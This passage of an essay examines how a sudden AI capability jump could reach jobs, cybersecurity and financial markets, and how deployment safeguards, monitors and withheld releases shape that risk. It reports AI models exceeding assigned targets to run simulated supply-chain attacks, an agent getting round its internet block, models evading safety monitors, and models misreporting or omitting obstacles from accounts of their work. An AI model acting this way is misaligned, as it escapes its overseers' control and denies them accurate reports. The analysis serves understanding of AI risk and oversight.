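They are more confident about the direction, because the return has been rising lately. A rise from 9 to 15 per cent would not look dramatic from outside. There would be no sudden jump when the loop passed its threshold, because the growth rate would only then begin to climb.

A self-sustaining loop might also affect much less than its supporters expect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI systems improve AI from the broad ones that most of the economy would pay for. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a model trains more cheaply, so AI systems get plenty of practice at that work. They get far less practice at running a hospital or negotiating a contract, where data are scarce and a mistake may take months to show.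 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but they expect mathematics and computer science to advance much further than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

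## How fast a new capability reaches the economy and public safety

An AI that speeds up research inside one company does no harm outside it until somebody uses what it produces. Harm could then spread in three main ways. Firms could replace workers with AI, though most take years to change how they work. Attackers could use it against computer systems or to make weapons, and may need only days. Investors could abruptly change their minds about what AI companies and their chips are worth, and share prices move within minutes. The same breakthrough could therefore change an accountant's job over several years but expose a hospital to new cyberattacks within days.

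### How many firms use AI

The best regular measure of AI adoption in the United States is a Census Bureau survey. It draws on a pool of 1.2 million businesses and surveys 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was 22 per cent by the end of July 2026 (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). The newest figure is 24.6 per cent for late September and early October, up from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 (Kent Applied, 2026, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

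Adoption therefore grew by about two-fifths in under eleven months, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Firms also predicted the growth, expecting in the winter surveys that 22 per cent would be using AI within six months, which is what the Census Bureau found in July. Growth may have sped up since then. In July firms expected a further rise of three points over six months, and most of that rise had come by early October. But the figures fluctuate from one fortnight to the next, so two readings are weak evidence.

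Charts of AI adoption among US firms can show a false jump in November 2025, when the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its survey question. The Bureau had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new question also counts firms that use AI only to draft emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that before the change, adoption as measured by the narrower question had grown by 68 per cent in a year, from a low base.

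Other surveys give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI. Its data apparently come from Ramp, which issues payment cards to firms and whose customers may not be typical. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's own training programme.

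| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes | Used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Used AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% (average of six surveys to October 2026) |
| Individuals in the US | Used generative AI for work | about 41% (November 2025) |
| US businesses, apparently Ramp's customers | Paid for an AI product or service | more than half (September 2026) |
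| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme | Used AI in their business | 86% (August 2026) |

Even the lowest of these figures overstates how far AI has changed work. Tran reports that about half of the AI-using businesses in a February survey appeared not to use it for any specific task. The Census working paper found that 57 per cent of users used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 15 per cent of the Goldman Sachs group had fully built AI into their core operations.

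### What has happened to jobs

Few firms have cut staff because of AI. In the Census working paper, 66 per cent of firms using AI did so only to help workers with their tasks, and AI had reduced employment in 2 per cent of firms. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6 per cent of AI users had cut staff and 5 per cent had added staff.

Firms can employ fewer people by not hiring, which is easier than dismissing staff and doesn't show up in counts of dismissals. Small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay somebody off, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*. Less hiring would most affect people looking for their first job. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

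The cause of that gap is in dispute. A company that hired too many people a few years ago, or that now pays more to borrow, will also stop hiring beginners first. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, thinks layoffs blamed on AI mostly reflect earlier over-hiring. The Census working paper gives some support to the view that AI is responsible. Firms that had put AI into more of their business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report falling employment. Whether individual workers used AI for their own tasks made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, but if it holds up, the effect on jobs depends on how deeply firms reorganise around AI, which happens slowly.

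A new AI capability is most likely to have a fast effect in programming, because software companies adopted AI early and can test code easily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. If writing code wasn't the main constraint on most products, a much better coding model would mainly increase the work waiting at the next stage.

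### Citrini's crisis and Citadel's reply

The best-known account of a rapid shock to jobs is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary memo from June 2028 that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published in February 2026 as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent (Fortune, 2026). Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers (Fortune, *Citadel demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*). People who lose their salaries spend less, and the damage reaches the $13 trillion home mortgage market (Invezz, *Citrini research*, 2026). Share prices dipped that week, partly because of the memo, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026).

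Two days after the essay appeared, Flight (2026) replied for Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 per cent, that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and that the share of people using AI daily at work looked stable. His most interesting argument was that replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more computation than AI used at the time, so a rush to automate would push up the price of compute. Firms would keep a worker once the computation for a task cost more than the person doing it.

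Flight is right about office work as a whole, because the chips in place at the end of 2025 could support between a few million and a few tens of millions of agents, against about a billion knowledge workers. But Citrini's scenario requires far fewer agents. American unemployment would have to rise by about six percentage points, or roughly 10 million jobs in a labour force of about 170 million. Some of those jobs would be lost because customers had stopped spending, not because an agent had taken over the work. If an agent could do a whole job, the existing chips might be nearly enough. Most agents can't yet do a whole job, and most firms aren't ready to let them try. These limits protect office workers in 2026 more than a chip shortage does.

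The argument about price is stronger, because it applies to any number of jobs. A firm saves money by using AI for a task only if:

chip-hours per task × price of a chip-hour < cost of a person doing the task

Suppose paying a person to do a task costs $50, and an agent needs 20 chip-hours at $5 each. The agent costs $100, so the person keeps the work. If a new method cuts the computation to a tenth, the agent costs $10, and the price of a chip-hour would have to rise fivefold, to $25, before the person was competitive again. H100 rents rose by only about 30 per cent during the shortage of spring 2026, though demand after a breakthrough could push them up much further.

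Citadel Securities' *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026), from the same month, acknowledges this gap, saying that its argument holds "absent imminent breakthroughs that reduce compute intensity". The sudden-release argument is about exactly such a breakthrough. The reply therefore counters a scenario in which firms scale up today's methods, but does little to rule out one in which somebody finds a method that needs much less compute.

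The cost of a fixed level of AI performance is also falling at least ninefold a year, without any single breakthrough. Flight (2026), *The Economics of Intelligence*, argues that spending can still rise because people don't keep giving AI the same tasks. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the task's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step task involves reading about 5 million tokens and a 1,000-step task about 500 million. Storing earlier results avoids much of the rereading, so the actual growth is slower. Flight also quotes Uber's technology chief, who said in April that he had already used up his AI budget. If that was the budget for the whole year, Uber was spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate.

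Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) frames the question better than either side did in February by focusing on the cost of a useful piece of finished work. That cost is probably falling quickly for work that models can already do, while longer and harder work starts out expensive and becomes cheap later. Firms would then automate one kind of task after another, as each becomes cheaper to do with AI than with a person. This would be gradual even if the technology improved very fast.

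Flight's other evidence is useful but limited. By April, job advertisements had risen since May 2025 by 18 per cent for software and accountancy and by 9 per cent for customer service and for banking and finance, although advertisements overall had fallen 4 per cent. The rise in fields other than software makes it less likely that, as a critic had suggested, firms were hiring engineers only to install the AI that would replace everyone else. Flight also used software to analyse 9,646 transcripts of companies' earnings calls, and it classed 5 per cent of firms as describing AI as a substitute for workers and 43 per cent as describing it as a complement. This evidence is weaker, because executives have reasons not to say publicly that they plan to replace their staff.

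His strongest point is that total output can't rise sharply while total spending collapses, because somebody must buy whatever the economy produces. But this doesn't rule out a recession in which output falls too, or years in which the owners of AI do well while many office workers struggle.

Ordinary work will probably change gradually, and the figures so far are consistent with that. Hiring is the exception, because a company can freeze recruitment in a single meeting, even though redesigning its work around AI takes years. If thousands of companies froze recruitment after the same announcement, young people could feel a sudden shock from a technology those companies had barely started to use.

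### Attackers don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption by firms doesn't hold back misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, and an attacker needs very little compute. About 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, running 700 agents at 100 tokens per second each would take between a dozen and 500 recent Nvidia chips, depending on how much text the agents had to reread. A model that needed four times as much computation would take at most about 2,000 chips. Anyone with the money can rent that many almost immediately.

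The size of the world's stock of AI chips matters much less for attacks than for jobs. Replacing 10 million workers would take a large share of the world's chips, while a serious attack could run on a small part of one data centre. A breakthrough in what models can do would be enough to create the danger, even without millions of spare chips. A large stock would matter if many groups attacked at once, though defenders could use the same chips to run AI that finds and repairs flaws.

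Defenders, unlike attackers, have to wait for firms to adopt new tools. Kent Applied puts the share of American health care and social assistance businesses using AI at 27.6 per cent, so nearly three-quarters don't use it at all, including for security. Many depend on software suppliers to protect them. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 per cent of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees should use it.

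Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are one of the clearest signs of how fast AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks can change. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model went beyond its assigned targets and, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

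A rise from 6 to 29 per cent needn't mean that the underlying ability jumped. On the standard formula for test scores, it is about the same distance as a rise from 5 to 27 per cent, in the range where steady improvement starts to show in the score. But a company under attack cares about the success rate. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48 per cent when each has a 6.3 per cent chance, and about 97 per cent when each has a 29.2 per cent chance. A simulation can't fully reproduce a real defender who notices something odd and disconnects the system, and AISI measured what the model chose to do as well as what it was able to do.

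Biological harm doesn't depend on firms adopting anything either, but it does require physical work, and faster software doesn't remove the need for equipment, materials and practical skill. The one randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, published in 2026, found no significant difference in how many completed all the tasks between those with a model's help and those with only the internet. It used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to later ones. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

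A sudden shock is more plausible for cyberattacks. Attackers can use a new ability on the day they get access to the model, while companies may take months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. Developers' limits on who may use their most capable hacking models are meant to give companies some of that time. Biology is harder to predict, because knowledge could spread overnight but laboratory work would still take time. The trial is somewhat reassuring about beginners, but it provides little evidence about skilled people with money, the group that worried Anthropic.

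### When the chips themselves lose value

The quickest shocks so far have been financial. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seemed to have cost far less to build than its American rivals. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's value in a day. The shares fell before anyone had lost a job to R1, because investors feared that if good models needed less computation, the world would need fewer chips.

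That fear is the reverse of the sudden-release argument, in which a better method makes every existing chip more useful. Either could be right, depending on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper. If a method halves the computation per task and customers ask for three times as many tasks, chip use rises by 50 percent. If they ask for only 50 percent more tasks, it falls by 25 percent. Economists call the first case the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. After R1, growth in demand easily outweighed the efficiency gain, and by late 2026 Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year before.

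Share prices fell again in the autumn of 2026, this time without a new method to trigger it. The technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 set a record on 6 October. In early November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent after voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20 per cent below its record, and Anthropic's shares, which had gone on sale the week before, at one point traded 11 per cent below their offer price (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026).

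AI stocks fell while American inflation was 3.8 per cent and the government had announced new tariffs, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Interest rates were also rising, and Nvidia's chief executive left and returned within eleven days. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports that Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI said the central bank had not caused most of AI's troubles, but that their timing was no coincidence. The Indian broker JM Financial thought poor earnings had little to do with the sell-off and that investors had changed their minds about the cost of money, the political permission to build, and the quality of the financing, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026).

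Accumulated compute matters here because of how it is financed. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million and borrows $80 million of it. If the chips' resale value then falls by a quarter, the company owes more than they are worth, even though they run as fast as before. Lenders charge more interest on the next loan, so the company buys fewer chips and the chipmaker's sales fall too. This can start with a fall in chip rents, doubts about whether a customer will pay, or the release of a much faster chip.

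CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, shows how exposed such a company can be to borrowing costs. According to the German investor article *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026), it owed $47.5 billion at the end of September and expected to pay about $1.1 billion in interest in the last quarter of the year, about 30 per cent of its revenue in the previous quarter. By late November its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 per cent. At that rate, interest on all its debt would come to about $8.6 billion a year, around two-thirds of the revenue it expected for 2026. But most of the debt carries older terms, and CoreWeave can still borrow at lower rates when a strong customer stands behind the loan. Banks had just arranged $4.3 billion at about 7 per cent, secured on the chips for a large contract with Meta.

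Bad news about a customer can lower its suppliers' share prices. On 4 December CoreWeave's shares fell 12.2 per cent and Nvidia's 7.8 per cent after a report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). JM Financial noted that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, so Nvidia would have to cover part of the bill if OpenAI couldn't pay.

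The damage elsewhere has been modest compared with the drop in AI shares. By late November an index of American chipmakers was about 40 per cent below its peak and South Korea's main share index was 48.5 per cent below, while the S&P 500 was down only 8.1 per cent. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but interest rates and tariffs were also rising, so one month's figure can't be attributed to the fall in AI shares. Citrini's imagined crash also started from a market peak in October 2026, which was a good guess for technology shares, but the real fall began with lenders and voters rather than with unemployment.

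In terms of speed alone, finance best fits the idea of a sudden shock. Accumulated compute could cause a financial shock even without a breakthrough, and the more of the hardware companies buy with borrowed money, the larger that shock could be. A breakthrough might make it worse for some owners. For example, a method that needed more memory than older chips have would raise the value of the newest machines and reduce the value of older ones and of any loans secured on them.

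If an owner of AI chips went bankrupt, its lenders would take over the chips and rent or sell them to anybody who could pay, including a developer with a new method, without long contracts blocking its access. A crash would probably slow the growth of the world's compute for a few years but also put more of the existing compute on the market at short notice.

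## What deployment safeguards change

A developer with a much better method chooses who may use the resulting system and for what, no matter who holds the chips. The sudden-release argument depends on this choice making no difference, because its last premise is that nothing limits a new system's scale or prevents its misuse. In 2026, deployment safeguards did a fair amount to prevent misuse but much less to limit scale. Most of them also apply only to customers, so a sudden jump can still happen inside the company that developed the system.

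| Safeguard | Does it limit scale? | Does it limit misuse? | Does it cover the developer's own use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tiers and identity checks | Only while the approved group is small | Yes, unless somebody steals an approved account | No |
| Refusals and misuse classifiers | No | Yes, with leaks | Rarely |
| Monitoring of the model's own behaviour | No | Mainly catches the model acting without permission | Yes, at OpenAI |
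| Limits set by the data centre | On training more than on running copies | Weakly | Only if the developer accepts them |
| Staged release | For days or weeks | Gives time to find gaps | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes, from then on | Yes, if the developer stops its own runs |

### Deciding who may use what

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

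OpenAI sorts its customers into tiers. Most paying users get a model that refuses advanced hacking requests, while approved organisations in its Daybreak programme get more access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive work, Astra completed all of the company's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. Another tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a few Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for that work, and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

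An attacker must now pass the vetting or take over an account that has passed it. OpenAI says it plans for stolen accounts and for customers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several sessions.

The tiers did little to limit the number of users. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach ChatGPT's paying subscribers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is long enough to notice that a model is badly broken, but too short for a hospital to replace old software.

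### Checking each request

Misuse classifiers run on every conversation. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the set that OpenAI built for GPT-5.6. One classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the answer if the pattern looks harmful. Another quickly flags anything about hacking or biology, and a slower program reasons about whether the flagged answer breaks the rules. This saves compute because most conversations never reach the slow check.

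With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is doing something unauthorised. The monitor covers all use outside OpenAI in which Astra operates tools, and running it takes significant compute.

Searching for weaknesses before release takes little compute by comparison. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals on many subjects) in GPT-5.6. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, about a third as fast as an H100, so 100,000 H100s could do the same work in just over two hours. That is well under 1 per cent of the compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

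The running cost of monitoring matters more if a breakthrough makes the main model cheaper. Suppose monitoring costs 5 per cent as much as running the model, and a new method cuts the cost of the model tenfold but does nothing for the monitor. The total cost per token then falls only sevenfold, from 1.05 units to 0.15, and monitoring rises from about a twentieth of the total to a third. A company under pressure to cut prices would be tempted to cut back on monitoring. These figures are invented, but the problem would arise whenever the monitor fell in cost more slowly than the model.

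More use also means more chances for an unsafe answer to get through. On OpenAI's severe biology prompts, Astra answered safely 99.8 per cent of the time, against 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer from Astra, and would almost certainly get one from Sol. After 1,000 tries, the chance with Astra would be 86 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards would catch many of them or close the account first. OpenAI also thinks a would-be bioweapon maker needs repeated, tailored help, so one unsafe answer does limited damage, though one may be enough for a hacker.

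The November release of GPT-6.2 made these layers much more important. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had put models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's on open sale two weeks after restricting that model to vetted teams. The new models came with tighter default limits on risky requests, and OpenAI admitted that they were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). PYMNTS's claim that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as they do is therefore too strong.

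But the model still has the ability. In an internal test using recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who gets round its refusals now has access to a stronger model. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, and OpenAI then adjusted the refusals.

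### What a data centre's owner can see

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company could in principle watch for a sudden change in how they are used. It knows who the tenant is, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart studied such signals for treaties between states. They thought it would probably be difficult to tell one kind of work from another by power draw if someone were determined to cheat.

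They preferred to cap the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with one another but have only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still send out text, so it could run a finished model, but it couldn't join thousands of other chips in a large training run.

Such a cap would slow a developer that wanted to divert rented chips into training, but it would do nothing to stop one that already had a powerful model from running a million copies, the danger that would develop faster. Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before anyone could use them.

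### The developer's own copies

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an OpenAI test, not for a customer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had the safeguards it needed but hadn't applied them to the test.

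OpenAI's rules already covered part of the problem. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For Astra, the company encrypted saved copies of the model, tested its alignment before staff could use it, and restricted internal use at first. It also monitored all work with tools, gave people the power to stop it, and paused work that didn't comply. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

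Those controls check what the copies are doing, but the company can still run as many as its chips allow. Some steps also move only as fast as people do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a monitor raised the alarm 15 minutes after an agent in training got round its internet block, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. At 100 tokens a second, an agent can write 900,000 tokens in that time.

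The monitors may be getting less effective. When testers instructed Astra to evade them, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these tests were adversarial and that Astra broke security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the next system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this monitoring even better in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for its ability to help improve AI, the ability that matters most for the software feedback loop. thezvi thinks the internal controls "are not nothing" but would not be enough when it mattered most.

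### What holding back does to the gap

A company can go further and withhold a model from all or nearly all of the public. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview were the first big case of 2026. In June, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

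OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task and failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, OpenAI wanted a model that didn't give up when a task got hard, but a more persistent model was more likely to exceed the limits set for it.

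The public waited about seven weeks for a replacement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, after OpenAI had resumed its paused training with the models' internet access cut off. The delay did not remove the fault entirely. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart, Sol, omit obstacles from reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

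Withholding a model protects people from its faults and from misuse, but the developer meanwhile gets used to abilities that nobody else has seen. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, a company that withholds each new model for six months is about seven points ahead of what the public knows, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Safeguards can therefore add to a shock, because society meets six months of progress at once when the model is released. A two-month delay would leave a gap of only about two points.

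The clearest example came in December. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the two companies used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and told the American government before anybody else. On 2 December three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day the National Security Agency, which had signed that statement, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate statement.

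Several large technology companies then urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low the next day, while shares in two big security companies rose more than 13 per cent. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but he couldn't give all the details yet. So the public experienced a small financial shock from an ability it had no access to, and was told little about what to do beyond replacing the encryption.

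I still think the companies were right not to publish the method, but this kind of secret is hard to keep once hundreds of organisations have to act on it.

### How long a hold can last

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. With that lag, a developer that starts selling a model in September should expect a downloadable model of about the same ability in January. Access tiers, classifiers and withdrawal can't control how people use downloaded copies, and one server with eight H100s can run a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

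If the developer releases nothing, followers may take longer to catch up, because they learn from the leader's products. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that the leading American developers' sixteenfold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

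A rough calculation gives nearly the same 13 months. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute adds chips at 3.4-fold a year. Its effective compute then grows 3 × 3.4 = 10.2-fold a year, and the time it needs to match what the leader has today is

t = ln 16 / ln 10.2 = 2.77 / 2.32 ≈ 1.2 years

or about 14 months. The same sum for smaller groups gives:

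| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Time to match, if its chips grow 3.4-fold a year | Time to match, if it buys no more chips |
|---|---|---|
| A sixteenth | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| A hundredth | 2.0 years | 4.2 years |
| A thousandth | 3.0 years | 6.3 years |

This assumes that followers learn every new method at once. Secrecy would lengthen the times, and copying would shorten them. Small groups can also skip the wait by downloading whatever a larger follower publishes. The first row is therefore the relevant one for most of the public, and exclusive access to a new ability is unlikely to last much more than a year.

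When a company holds back a model out of caution, the public is protected only until the least careful of the other leading developers releases an equally capable one. The typical leader on Epoch AI's index has kept its place for about seven weeks, so a rival usually reaches the same level within two months and could then end that protection by selling its model.

A restricted release also gives followers something to copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on another's harmless programming answers may pick up skills that also work for hacking, but not the original's safeguards. In OpenAI's own test, attackers' average success at extracting its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. But ChinaTalk points out that a programming agent's actions, such as editing a file or running a test,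 often happen on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record them. Since tests show whether code works, a follower can learn from those recordings without seeing any reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, within about seven months of the announcement. Britain's cybersecurity agency has advised organisations to finish the early part of their migration by January 2031, four years away. If other developers can repeat the discovery within 14 months, many organisations will still be unprotected, though the companies that made it will have secured their own systems in time. Outsiders can't say how likely a repeat is, because the companies have kept the method and timing of the discovery secret.

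### Release steadily, or wait for the defences?

OpenAI argues that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. Limits on access also hurt defenders, and OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. In 2023, Altman made the broader argument that people adapt to AI by using it. If they can use each model soon after it is finished, no single release can confront them with a year of unfamiliar advances at once.

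Restricting access to a model can help defenders, who need time to write fixes and install them on every machine, while attackers can exploit a flaw at once. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes when OpenAI announced the model. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. If it had put the same model on general sale without limits, attackers could have found many of these flaws at the same time as the maintainers.

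However, finding vulnerabilities is faster than fixing them. Maintainers have to review each patch, and then the owners of the machines have to install it, so a two-week head start is long enough to protect only the best-run systems.

There is less evidence that society adapts by meeting weaker models first than supporters of this view suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example, computer security after the first internet worms, shows that people can recover from repeated attacks over decades, but not how quickly they could do so now. The encryption case is a rare one where the speed was measured. The American standards body finalised its post-quantum standards in 2024, and by December 2026 about 70 per cent of internet traffic in Britain had that protection, according to the British agency's technology chief. That is fast, but a few large companies carry much of the world's internet traffic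 and can switch it over centrally. The rest of the work stretches to 2031, probably because it can't be done that way.

Engineers had prepared that far because of a public warning about a different threat, quantum computers, without anyone releasing a codebreaking AI. A clear warning can start the adaptation that supporters of steady release hope to get by releasing models.

I would treat office work and hacking differently. For office work, there is little reason to delay release, because firms take years to reorganise, the harm comes slowly, and the practice is valuable. For hacking, a delay makes sense when there is a specific repair to finish and defenders are already using the model to finish it. If no repair is under way, a delay mostly widens the gap. I'm less sure about biology, because there may be no patch to wait for, and a few months' delay might only postpone the risk.

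Competition makes these safeguards harder to sustain. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice nonprofit, notes that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to take customers, investors and staff. In 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies are most likely to loosen their safeguards when several of them reach the same breakthrough at the same time, which is also when the public would need those safeguards most.

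### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with laws including the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's law goes further than California's on safeguards, since it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the EU rules, OpenAI reviews at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. California mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, one of the few legal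 duties that apply before a model's public release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

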